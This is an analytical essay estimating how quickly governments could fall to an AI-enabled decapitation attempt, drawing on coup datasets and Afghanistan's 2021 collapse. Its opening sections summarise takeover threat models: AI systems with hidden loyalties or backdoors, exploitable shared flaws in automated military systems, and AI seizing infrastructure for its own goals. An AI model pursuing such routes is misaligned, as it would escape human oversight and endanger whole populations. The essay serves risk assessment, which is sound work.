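# How quickly human institutions could collapse under an AI-enabled decapitation attempt

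## What a decapitation attempt is, and why some expect AI to make it quick

A decapitation attempt is a sudden effort to disable an institution by removing its leaders or cutting them off from the people who carry out their orders. Foreign armies and plotters inside governments have made such attempts many times. Some now claim that artificial intelligence could make one fast and thorough enough to bring down a modern government within days or even hours, whether the AI takes orders from a small group of people or acts on goals of its own.

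From outside, a government can seem to depend on only a few people and systems. One person at the top approves the big decisions, a few dozen others pass them down, and all of them rely on a small number of buildings, networks and broadcast channels. The strategist Edward Luttwak based a well-known 1960s handbook on this dependence. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) quotes his account of a coup, in which plotters infiltrate a "small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to remove the government's control over the rest.

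Orders have no effect, though, until people carry them out, and any of those people can stall, refuse or stay at home. Quinlivan puts the police of a generally orderly country, the United States, at a little over 2 uniformed officers per 1,000 people. Where security forces have to keep order by force, as they did in Northern Ireland, the figure can reach 20 per 1,000. For a country of ten million, that means roughly 20,000 to 200,000 people, not counting civilian staff such as tax inspectors and power-station engineers.

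In Luttwak's model of a coup, a small group rapidly seizes power, and then the rest of the government and the population quickly accept the new authorities. The seizure can be over in a morning, but the acceptance sometimes doesn't last. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, the researcher Tom Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government that had come to power in a coup ended up handing over to a more democratic one because too much of society was unhappy with how the soldiers ran the country.

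### The basic terms

The killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 is a clear example of a decapitation attempt. It was also a coup, because the killers belonged to a conspiracy inside the state. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. The definition also covers failed attempts, such as those by the Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 and by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, in 1962. Powell and Thyne still maintain their list, and they tentatively added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026.

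A decapitation attempt does not count as a coup if the attackers are foreigners. The Tanzanian army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, but Powell and Thyne leave the episode out of their coup data because outsiders were the main actors.

They also leave out self-coups, in which a leader already in office illegally tries to escape the limits on that office. Khaled el-Azm, for example, became premier of Syria in 1962 by a vote of the assembly and then tried to take powers that the constitution did not give him. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 and treats suddenness as part of the definition. Davidson uses the word more loosely. In an interview with AXRP, he gives Venezuela as the best example, a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that observers widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. The choice of definition matters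 for estimating speed, because a leader who spends years packing the courts with loyalists may end a democracy, but such cases tell us little about whether a government could fall within days.

A key node is a person, office, channel or system whose loss would stop many other parts of the institution from working. The national radio station is the classic example. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explains on AXRP that plotters have so often wanted the station because a credible broadcast saying the generals have already changed sides reaches every barracks at once, and a unit that hears no contradiction has reason to believe it.

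A soldier, official or unit defects when it stops obeying the lawful authority, either by joining the challenger or by standing aside. In another tactic from Singh's book, a plotter calls the senior commanders together, announces that they all support the coup, and waits to see who objects. A general who says nothing and then keeps the troops in barracks has defected by standing aside, even without taking any visible action.

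A personalist regime is one whose appointments and decisions depend on one ruler more than on a party, an army or rules. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, give Muammar Qaddafi's Libya as an example. In dictatorships, researchers look for signs such as whether the ruler controls promotions in the security forces, commands those forces personally, or created them. A ruler's appointees may have strong reasons to work together to stay in power after the ruler falls, so the claim that such a regime must fall with its ruler needs evidence.

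### The claim of rapid takeover, step by step

People who warn of a fast takeover often illustrate it with a scenario, such as a president hacking the army's robots or a company secretly building a swarm of drones. The vivid details make it hard to see which part of the scenario the conclusion depends on. Here is the argument without them.

1. An AI system, or the people who control it, gains some decisive capability, or gains access to the machinery of the state.
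2. It seizes or disables the institution's key nodes, all at about the same time.
3. The rest of the institution cannot work out what has happened and respond before the matter is settled.
4. Obedience passes to the new controller.

The first step is technical, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways to achieve it: AI systems that replace staff and obey only one leader, AI systems with a hidden loyalty, and a monopoly on the strongest tools for hacking, strategy and weapons design. According to the report, all of these required much more advanced AI than existed in April 2025. The first two also require institutions to put AI into important jobs, which governments and armies decide for themselves.

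Step two is also mostly technical. The argument requires taking nearly every important system offline at once, which is much harder than taking down one ministry. Forethought points out that if a single developer's AI hurriedly designed most of an army's autonomous systems, many of them might share the same flaws, so an attacker who found a few flaws could attack most of the force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists other ways into such systems, including backdoors, political subversion and instructions that insiders secretly insert. Engineers and auditors know what to look for when they check a particular system for these weaknesses, though they may get the answer wrong.

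The third step is the first to depend on claims about people as well as machines. Forethought expects advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, which no cabinet can match. But how quickly a garrison or a provincial governor responds depends on standing orders, habit, and whom they believe. Confusion can also work against the attacker. A garrison that cannot hear from the capital cannot receive the new ruler's orders, and its officers may keep following the last lawful orders they received.

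Step four is almost entirely a claim about human behaviour, at least in an institution staffed by humans. Davidson is persuaded by Singh's explanation that soldiers dread fighting one another and want to be on the winning side, so each does what they expect the others to do. This is why a minority can sometimes get an army to go along with a coup even when the army would rather have kept the old government. It is also why coups are very rare in mature democracies, where, as Forethought notes, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too. Dia's attempt in Senegal failed at this step because he could not gain support throughout the military.

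Automation could change this last step. The automated share is the part of an institution's coercive or administrative work done by machines that need no human consent to carry out an order. Where that share is large, obedience depends on software and access, and whoever wins the first two steps may get the fourth with almost no further effort. Where it is small, the new controller still has to win over tens of thousands of people. This reasoning underlies the idea of an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of power by a small group in which AI does work that would otherwise need many human supporters. Forethought adds that not every soldier would need replacing, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. That is true of some past coups, but it means the outcome still depends on people, since the rest of the army has to stay out of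 it.

### Three kinds of attacker

It matters a good deal who is making the attempt, because evidence about one kind of attacker can be nearly useless for another.

The first is a state using AI against another state. This has arguably happened already. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, describes the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the strike against Iran's supreme leader in February as operations that relied on AI. The relevant evidence comes from wars and from the killing or capture of leaders, and datasets of coups exclude these cases by design. A foreign state may be very good at steps one and two, but nobody in the target's chain of command owes it obedience, so the president's deputies can still be giving orders the day after it removes the president.

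Insiders who use AI against their own state may be officers, heads of government or executives of the companies that supply the AI. A general or a president already has authority, and their orders can look lawful to the people who receive them. The history of coups and self-coups is directly relevant to these attackers, but less so to a company executive, who may control an army's software without the authority to command its troops.

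There is no record of an AI system successfully taking power for itself, so estimates of its chances have to rely on the cases of foreign powers and insiders. Neither fits, because the AI would have no lawful claim on anyone's obedience, like a foreign power, but might already be running inside critical systems, like an insider.

Forethought is the main source for the view that insiders could succeed, and quickly. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, largely agrees. It acknowledges that the scenarios may sound far-fetched, and that power might stay spread out if many companies had comparable AI or if AI progress slowed.

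The campaign group PauseAI holds that a takeover by AI systems acting for themselves could be sudden or could take months, depending on how capable the system is. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent systems would probably end up running much of the economy and its infrastructure anyway, and could then commandeer it. On that view, step two hardly needs an attack, because people will already have handed over the key nodes. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who fear extinction from AI also tend to think that automated AI research will soon speed up progress dramatically, which gives them less reason to expect a long warning.

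Doubters raise different objections. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically leave out the concrete physical pathway and present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. Some critics say that a large population of AI systems would struggle, as human plotters do, to coordinate, keep secrets and hold on to what they seize. Others take the danger seriously but think people are more likely to lose control gradually, by handing over one function at a time.

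### The comparison with Chile in 1973

Chin also looks for a historical parallel to a sudden AI takeover, which few others have done, and chooses the 1973 coup in Chile. On September 11 of that year, the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and his Popular Unity government, ending 46 years of democratic rule and beginning 17 years of dictatorship. Popular Unity had won 44 percent of the vote in the congressional elections that March, up from 36 percent in 1970, but this support did not save the government once the military defected. Chin takes the coup to illustrate that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful actor with hostile aims, and thinks it conceivable that an autonomous AI could one day arrange something similar by coordinating events remotely, with few signs that it was doing so.

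Chile's coup does show that a government with broad support can fall fast, but it is much less useful as a model for an AI takeover. Chin concedes that humans carried out the whole coup, but it matters even more that those humans were the armed forces. They had the weapons, the bases and a chain of command that soldiers were used to obeying, so they had already done the hardest part of step four when the shooting started. An AI working from a distance would have none of this. It would have to recruit officers or take over their equipment, and any officer it approached could report it.

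A second mismatch is that a coup needs people's obedience, while the AI in Chin's pathway for a sudden takeover does not. That pathway comes from a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons, builds drones and drives humanity extinct, and nobody in the story changes sides. We can therefore learn something from Chile about how people who serve a state transfer their loyalty, but very little about an attacker that intends to do without them.

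Chile is also a single case, chosen because the coup succeeded. Someone who had read only about Senegal in 1962 would get the impression that governments are hard to overthrow.

### How to assess a claim of rapid collapse

Testing the four-step argument against a particular institution means replacing impressions like these with estimates. The work goes most easily in this order:

1. Decide what would count as collapse, and when the clock starts and stops.
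2. Find out how often past coups have succeeded against states of the same kind, and how long they took.
3. Model how officials and soldiers choose between obeying, waiting and defecting.
4. Judge what the loss of the leader would do by itself.
5. Do the same for the loss of communications and infrastructure.
6. Check the institution for features that slow a collapse or speed it up, such as named successors or rival armed forces.
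7. Adjust the estimate for what AI changes, above all the automated share.
8. Put the pieces together as a range, and mark which parts rest on evidence and which on judgement.

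## Defining collapse and timing it

Kabul fell to the Taliban on August 15, 2021, but published accounts differ widely on how long the Afghan government took to collapse. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which audited US spending in the country, reported in *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) that the whole collapse took less than four months and its final stage 10 days. The broadcaster VOA described an 11-day offensive. *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) at West Point, the US military academy, dates the campaign to the four months after President Joe Biden announced the withdrawal of all US forces.

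These figures are all valid, but they are measured from different starting events, and the choice of endpoint could also have varied. An assessor can say how quickly a collapse happens only after specifying what ended and when the count began.

### What has to end

People use the word collapse for at least four different events:

1. The leader is gone, whether dead, captured, abroad or cut off from everyone who takes orders.
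2. Most of the institution's members no longer act on orders from its lawful chain of authority.
3. A rival holds power.
4. Basic functions stop, so that nobody pays salaries, patrols the streets or hears cases in court.

The best definition of collapse is the loss of obedience. Once its soldiers and officials stop following orders, a government can't defend itself, even if the president is safe in the palace.

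These events can happen at different times and in any order. In Afghanistan, obedience broke down before the president left. By the time Ashraf Ghani fled the country, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023). The seventh, the 215th Corps in Helmand, fought on for two more days while the Taliban occupied the presidential palace, and stopped only when it was told to.

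The timing was different for basic state functions. Many soldiers and police had gone unpaid for months before the government fell. SIGAR found that the ministries of finance, health and economy and the central bank kept doing some of their basic work under the Taliban, who left most lower-ranking civil servants in their jobs. If collapse means the end of all state functions, the Afghan state never fully collapsed.

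Evidence for one of these events is easily mistaken for evidence of another. If an attacker could remove a president within an hour, the leader could be lost quickly, but the government might not collapse or be taken over as fast. An army that obeys nobody has collapsed, but it has been taken over only once it obeys a new controller. An argument for rapid takeover therefore has to show that this obedience would also come quickly.

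Obedience is also the hardest of the four to measure, since nobody can tell whether "most members" still obey without knowing how many members there are. The Afghan security forces had about 300,000 people on their books. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, claimed that at least 80 percent of them were "ghosts" who had deserted, died or never existed, and whose salaries other people collected. Some former officers told SIGAR that ghost soldiers had largely ceased to be a problem in the army by 2021. It is unclear who was right, but one official reportedly learned shortly before the collapse that 700 police were defending Kandahar City, rather than the 14,000 he had counted on. A force like that may be much closer to collapse than it looks on paper.

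### The seven-day rule

Researchers who count coups need an end point they can check from news reports, and most use a rival holding power for a week. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize and hold power for at least seven days. They follow a convention from Thompson's 1973 work and call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

O'Kane had proposed an alternative in 1987, under which a coup succeeds when it installs a government of the conspirators' choosing. This sounds closer to what most people mean by success, but plotters don't always want to govern. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, the coup leaders banned members of the military from running in the elections that followed. To apply O'Kane's test, a researcher would have to know what the plotters had really wanted, which is harder than counting days because coup leaders almost always say they want democracy.

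The rule is a reasonable way to sort outcomes, but it doesn't measure speed. A coup counts as a success if the plotters still hold the palace a week later, whether they took it in forty minutes or after five days of street fighting. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) describes another dataset that records the day each event began and whether it succeeded, which isn't enough to calculate how long it took.

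The rule also doesn't require anyone outside the capital to obey. A coup would count as a success if a junta held the palace for eight days and then fell, even if every provincial garrison ignored it. The Soviet plotters who deposed Gorbachev for three days count as failures, but anyone defending an institution would want to know who gave orders during that time and who followed them.

The attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026 is a recent example. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes soldiers fighting forces loyal to the military government across the capital for several hours before the defence ministry claimed control. State media blamed "hundreds of disaffected soldiers" for an attack on an airbase, which loyal troops retook within hours, according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). When Powell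 and Thyne added the attempt to their list, they promised to code the outcome within a week. Under their rule it is a failure, but that code doesn't record how many units stayed in barracks to see who would win.

### When the clock starts

The measured time to collapse can depend even more on the starting point than on the end point. An assessor can count from the first preparation, the first overt act or the first major defection.

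The first preparation is the earliest step someone takes towards this particular attempt, such as sounding out an officer. Counting from that step gives the time the attacker needed, which is also the time in which someone might have given a warning. Often nobody can date that step. Powell and Thyne leave plots and rumours out of their data, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. They rejected 167 entries from earlier lists of coups because nobody had openly challenged the executive. This makes their data more reliable, but it also excludes real plots that ended during preparation.

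The first overt act is the first visible move to take power, and it is usually the easiest starting point to date. Timing a collapse from it is useful to a defender who wants to know how long they would have to respond once an attack was obvious.

Counting from the first major defection measures how fast obedience declines once it starts to. Deciding which defections are major takes judgement, and a sensible test is whether the unit was large or well known enough for others to notice. The time of the defection can also be uncertain, because a commander who is standing aside may look merely cautious for the first few hours.

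News reports tend to leave out the preparation and count only the overt phase, which makes collapse look faster than it was. Preparation also shortens the overt phase. Plotters who have spent a year winning over colonels may need only a morning to take the capital. A short overt phase can therefore be a sign of long preparation rather than of a fragile institution.

The same thing happened on a small scale in Jaghatu, in Afghanistan's Ghazni Province. A local woman quoted by SIGAR recalled that the security forces resisted the Taliban for only an hour and a half. By then the forces had been surrounded for a week, had run out of food and were drinking rainwater.

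Dating the start of a collapse too early is also a mistake. The start should be an event that helps explain why the collapse came when it did. SIGAR lists eight systemic failings, from corruption to badly trained advisers, that built up over 20 years of American involvement. With enough hindsight, one could use them to date the collapse from 2002, but an army can last for decades with serious weaknesses.

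A forecast that an AI system could bring down a government in hours usually concerns only the overt phase, so the fair comparison is with the overt phase of an ordinary coup. The forecast sounds extraordinary when compared with the months or years that a past collapse took from its first preparation.

### Afghanistan in 2021

On February 29, 2020, the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar, under which all US troops and contractors would leave Afghanistan. The Afghan government was not a party to it. The agreement is the closest thing in this case to a first preparation, since within a few months the Taliban had begun an offensive that tested the agreement's limits. The agreement was not itself a plot against the state.

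Biden confirmed the withdrawal on April 14, 2021. In May the Taliban overran six army bases in Baghlan Province, where at least 200 soldiers surrendered. Another 26 outposts and bases in four other provinces surrendered after private negotiations, and these negotiated surrenders are a good marker for when major defections began. Zaranj was the first provincial capital to fall, on August 6, reportedly without a fight. Kabul fell nine days later, though the Taliban did not take the last provincial capital, in Panjshir, until September 6. They named an interim government the next day.

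| Clock starts | Days to the fall of Kabul, August 15, 2021 | Days to the interim government, September 7, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Doha agreement, February 29, 2020 | 533 | 556 |
| Biden's announcement, April 14, 2021 | 123 | 146 |
| May offensive, counted from May 1, 2021 | 106 | 129 |
| Fall of Zaranj, August 6, 2021 | 9 | 32 |

The time from the Doha agreement to the fall of Kabul was almost sixty times the time from the fall of Zaranj. The usual figure of ten days, counting both the first and the last, is accurate for the fall of the cities but a poor guide to how long an army takes to dissolve, because much of the army had dissolved before then. By June 19 the Taliban controlled 134 of Afghanistan's 407 districts and were contesting another 178.

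US air support shrank first. US forces carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came in the two months before the Doha agreement. Then, between April and June 2021, the Afghan air force lost three-quarters of the US-contracted technicians who maintained its aircraft. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the 215th Corps, told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawk helicopters were out of action within months. The Taliban had cut many of the roads, so isolated outposts depended on aircraft to bring ammunition and food and to evacuate the wounded.

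Military supply had also been failing. Ghani had centralised military purchasing to fight corruption, and the defence ministry then awarded only 49 of the 108 contracts planned for 2018 and 2019. Units ran short of food and fuel while some of their commanders colluded with contractors to steal some of what arrived.

A commander in that position had good reason to consider an offer to surrender. The Taliban took most districts through negotiated surrenders, often with local elders carrying the terms. In Laghman Province, talks over seven outposts lasted 10 days, and at least 120 soldiers and police reportedly received safe passage after handing over their weapons. Each deal made others more likely. A former senior official told SIGAR that unpaid police would leave their posts, and that nearby soldiers would then run too, assuming the police had made a deal.

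By the time Ghani fled on August 15, six of the army's seven corps had already gone. A squadron commander had reached Kabul the day before with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. He recalled that when the president left, anyone who could fly an aircraft fled to Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. Some Afghan and US officials believe that Kabul would not have fallen that day if Ghani had stayed. They may be right, but his departure explains when the government fell much better than it explains why the army collapsed.

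SIGAR's dates and airstrike figures are fairly solid, but its account of morale and motives relies on interviews with former ministers and generals, many of whom had reasons to blame Ghani, Washington or one another. The US defence and state departments mostly declined to answer questions, and the defence department disputed some of the conclusions. Even so, whichever official one believes, the loss of air support, the missing pay and the local deals all came well before August.

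The Afghan government overestimated how much time it had. On June 25, Ghani told Biden that his goal for the next six months was to stabilise the situation. On August 14, the day before Kabul fell, the army chief presented a plan that needed two weeks to revive the fallen corps and another four months to consolidate them.

Afghanistan is weak evidence for how quickly a decapitation attempt could bring down a government, because the Afghan government lost its foreign protector first and its leader last. Its ten-day collapse also followed almost eighteen months in which its soldiers had more and more reason to stop fighting.

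### A form for the assessor

An assessor can settle these choices in a four-line form before looking at any evidence about speed. The end point needs a minimum duration, because a unit that goes silent during a communications failure may not have defected. Seven days is convenient because it matches the coup data. The evidence should be something an outsider could observe, and if nobody can think of any, the claim isn't yet clear enough to test. Filling in the form twice, once from the first preparation and once from the first overt act, keeps readers from mistaking one interval for the other. The version below counts from the first major defection.

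| Line | What to write | Example: Afghanistan, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | The body whose members have to obey, with a realistic count of them | The seven corps of the Afghan army |
| End point | One of the four events, and how long it has to last | Loss of obedience: most corps no longer act on orders from Kabul, for at least seven days |
| Start point | First preparation, first overt act or first major defection, with a date | First major defection: the negotiated surrenders of May 2021 |
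| Evidence that the end point has been reached | Something an outsider could observe | At least four of the seven corps have surrendered, dissolved or stopped carrying out orders, and do not return to duty within the week; six had surrendered or dissolved by August 15 |

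## Starting from the record of coups

After defining collapse and deciding when to start timing, an assessor can make a first estimate from a base rate, which is how often similar events have turned out a certain way. The nearest thing to a base rate for an attack on a government from its own centre is the success rate of coups, which is about one in two.

That figure describes the past fairly well, but it needs a lot of adjustment before it can serve as a forecast for a particular country. It could be badly wrong for a rich, long-established democracy.

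### What the main datasets count

Powell and Thyne list 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded. They merged 14 earlier lists, which gave them 2,141 possible events, and then checked the doubtful events against newspapers and histories.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, run from the University of Illinois, has a broader list. Version 2.2.2 covers 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts that failed, and 281 conspiracies that never got as far as an attempt. The success rate depends on whether the conspiracies belong in the total:

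- Overt attempts only: 472 ÷ (472 + 408) = 472 ÷ 880, or about 54 percent.
- Conspiracies included: 472 ÷ 1,161, or about 41 percent.

The 54 percent figure is appropriate for an assessment that starts at the first overt act. For one that starts at the first preparation, 41 percent is closer but still too high, because it can't include plots that stayed secret.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its count of military coups with several others, including the one in Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*. The table adds the current Cline Center figures.

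| Dataset | Years | Overt attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Singh's *Seizing Power* | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

Some of the differences come from definitions. The Center for Systemic Peace requires the new executive to hold authority for at least a month, which probably helps explain its low rate. The Cline Center also includes self-coups and coups by rebels. The self-coups may raise its rate, because a leader already in office starts with an advantage.

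The five lists give similar rates, around one half, but they are far from independent measurements because they borrow from one another. Albrecht and colleagues started from Powell and Thyne's events, then dropped 34 and added 37. The Cline Center built its first version partly on the Center for Systemic Peace's data and later added Powell and Thyne's. Its last two big revisions added 161 events, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

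Some successful coups in these datasets also left the regime in place. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) lists 78 successful coups against dictatorships between 1970 and 2006. Of these, 38 ended the regime and 40 replaced only the leader. If half of all attempts succeed and half of those end the regime, roughly one attempt in four brings it down.

### Success by the plotters' rank

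Plotters who already belong to the political elite succeed far more often than those who don't. Albrecht and colleagues classify an attempt as an elite officer coup if its leaders were people such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the army or air force, or members of a ruling junta. They call all the others combat officer coups. Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt led a combat officer coup in 1952, when he was a colonel outside the political elite, and an elite officer coup in 1954, when he was still a colonel but sat on the junta.

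Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their coup attempts (about 146 of 191), and combat officers in 29 percent (about 83 of 286). The familiar success rate of one half is an average of these two very different groups, so an assessor who knows anything about the attacker's position should not use it.

Singh sorted coups by military rank alone, into those led by generals, by officers from major to colonel, and by captains and below. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, Orbach (2017) reports that Singh found that coups led by higher-ranking officers were more likely to succeed. Singh argues that this is because other officers believe a general who tells them the coup has already succeeded. In *Seizing Power*, another review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that the same correlation would appear if higher-ranking officers succeeded simply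 because they commanded more troops.

The difference matters for an attacker who has no rank but can imitate someone who does. If rank helps by shaping what other officers believe, a convincing forgery of a general's voice or orders might give the attacker some of the general's advantage for a while. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on July 20, 1944 assured their colleagues that the entire army had joined them, and Orbach writes that this influenced many officers while Hitler's fate was uncertain. It stopped working that afternoon, when Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. If rank helps because a general commands troops, a forgery would help the attacker even less, because the real general would still command them.

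On either account, the estimated chance of success for an attacker who can only imitate rank should start no higher than the combat officers' 29 percent, and probably lower. Those officers had real commissions and soldiers who knew them, and they still usually failed. In February 1936 a group of mostly lieutenants and captains killed several Japanese leaders and occupied large parts of central Tokyo. According to Orbach, they then became almost paralysed whenever they met a senior officer.

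An attacker who can direct a real general, through money, threats or a shared cause, should get a higher starting figure, but not the full 76 percent, because a reluctant general can pull out. Before dawn on April 2, 1989, four officers in Haiti, none above the rank of colonel, abducted the country's ruler, General Prosper Avril, and drove him to the airport to deport him. Avril's guards rescued him. The rebels had offered the presidency to a major general, and the attempt failed when he turned it down.

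A coup can also fail when the generals support it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes the failed Soviet attempt of August 1991 as a puzzle because all the high-level officers supported it. According to Orbach, the plotters called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey.

### How long the overt phase lasts

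No good dataset records how long coups take from the first overt act to the outcome, and Powell and Thyne complain that many older lists don't even give the day a coup happened. The evidence is therefore limited to scattered cases that historians and journalists have described in enough detail to time.

| Attempt | Approximate overt phase | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, July 1944 | Under a day | Failed |
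| Haiti, April 1970 | Two days, from the shelling of the palace until the rebel ships left | Failed |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Three days | Failed |
| Japan, February 1936 | Four days | Failed |
| Congo-Brazzaville, August–September 1968 | A month | President removed |

The Congolese case shows how uncertain such timings can be, since its overt phase lasted either one day or thirty-two, depending on how the events are grouped. The army ousted President Massemba-Débat on August 3 and reinstated him a day later. A leading officer set up a rival council on August 5, fighting broke out at the end of the month, and on September 4 the officer announced that the president had resigned. Powell and Thyne record two coups in August, while *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* treats the whole episode as one coup, dated September 4.

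Five cases are too few for a meaningful average, particularly when four of them failed. Quick, quiet successes may well be missing because they left so little to describe. Still, a few hours to four days is a reasonable working range for the overt phase of a coup that reaches a clear result.

Some coup attempts lead to much longer conflicts. In Democracy Paradox's 2022 podcast interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh gives the example of Spain, where a coup that neither side could finish turned into the Spanish Civil War. An assessor should leave some probability for fighting that lasts weeks or years.

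A forecast that an AI-enabled attacker could decide the outcome within days is therefore not unusual by the standards of ordinary coups, and even hours would not be unprecedented. The assumption that the attempt would succeed is the part of the forecast that needs justification.

### Why the success rate can mislead

Coup plotters choose when to act, and most want to avoid execution. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that the success rate of coups therefore measures how much risk plotters will accept and is weak evidence about the regimes they attack.

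In a simplified version of the reasoning, let *p* be the chance of success, *G* what the plotters would gain by succeeding, and *L* what they would lose by failing. If doing nothing is worth zero, an attempt makes sense once *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means once *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). Plotters for whom *G* equals *L* will wait until their chance of success reaches one half. If they all act as soon as it does, half of them will succeed, however strong or weak their governments are.

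If a government makes itself harder to overthrow, some plotters will give up and others will wait for a better moment, so the attempts that still go ahead may succeed about as often as before. Japan's Cherry Blossom Society, a group of mid-ranking officers, behaved much like this in the early 1930s, when it twice planned a coup and backed off after senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. Neither plan would appear as a failure in a list of overt attempts.

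The history of coups fits this argument reasonably well. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, about half of them successful, but only four or five a year since 2010. Success rates did not fall in the same way. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, and Singh (2022), in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, counts six successes in nine attempts over a later twelve-month period. Neither sample is large enough to show that coups have become easier. If each attempt still had a 50% chance of success, at least 12 of 18 would succeed about one time in eight.

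The idea that plotters wait for even odds does not easily explain the gap between ranks, because combat officers succeed only 29 percent of the time. Perhaps they have less to lose than generals do, or are worse at judging their chances. Either way, the success rate depends on who is willing to attempt a coup. An attacker that faces no personal danger, such as an AI system acting for itself, might act at odds that would deter any colonel, and so might both try and fail more often.

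Missing plots also distort the numbers. The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies include only those that came to light and appear in at least two sources. If another 281 went undiscovered, the success rate counted from the first preparation would drop from 41 to 33 percent, and the true number of undiscovered plots could be much larger.

Other errors lower the recorded success rate, because rulers invent failed attempts as well as plots. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* flags an attempt as possibly staged when the ruler is the only source of evidence for it and opponents accuse the ruler of arranging it.

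Powell and Thyne checked for reporting bias by examining the 171 events on earlier lists for which they could find no evidence. If Western newspapers had missed many coups in some regions or decades, these events should have clustered there, but they found no statistically significant clustering. That is mildly encouraging, though the test could not detect coups that nobody had listed.

The last problem is where coups happen. More than two-thirds of the attempts Powell and Thyne recorded took place in Africa and the Americas. Of the 29 attempts between 2010 and the publication of the Institute for Advanced Study's article, 22 were in countries in the bottom tier of the UN's Human Development Index. Singh told Democracy Paradox that coups are associated with three conditions: poverty, earlier coups, and a regime that is neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. Burkina Faso, for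 example, had two coups in 2022, eight months apart.

Even these conditions leave much unexplained. Thailand has had around twenty coups since 1932, despite being one of the world's fastest-growing economies since 1960. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (2016) notes that researchers have proposed about a hundred possible causes of coups without agreeing on a basic model. An assessor therefore can't rely only on a formula applied to a country's statistics.

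### Widening the estimate for a rich democracy

For a poor state with a recent coup, the record is a decent guide to an attempt's chance of success. Success rates in Powell and Thyne's data run from 46 percent in the Middle East to 56 percent in Asia, with Africa and the Americas in between. If the attacker's rank is unknown, 40 to 60 percent is a reasonable starting range.

Of the regions in Powell and Thyne's figures, Europe is the closest to a group of rich democracies, but it had only 12 coup attempts, 4 of them successful. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for that one-third success rate runs from about 10 to 65 percent. The European cases are also a poor match for rich democracies, since the successes include the coups in Greece in 1973 and Portugal in 1974, which both overthrew dictators.

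Adding coups from before 1950 could help a little. Orbach criticises Singh for starting in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe and Japan and fills the sample with newly independent states. But the interwar cases involve armies and governments from a century ago, so they are better for checking an estimate than for narrowing it.

Coup attempts are rare in established democracies. Singh suggests that these countries may be protected by their legitimacy, or by institutions that would catch most plots long before anyone moved. If officers there don't try because they correctly expect to fail, a typical attacker's chance of success is lower than the record of actual attempts implies. The scarcity of attempts should therefore lower the estimate as well as widen its range.

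For an overt attempt against a rich, established democracy, a reasonable starting range for the chance of success might be 5 to 65 percent, with a best guess of around 20. The upper bound comes from the European interval. The lower bound is set below that interval to allow for plotters who judged their chances poor and never tried. The best guess is a judgement, and an assessor could reasonably put it at 10 or 30. An attempt by a serving chief of staff belongs in the upper part of the range, and one by an outsider with forged orders belongs near the bottom.

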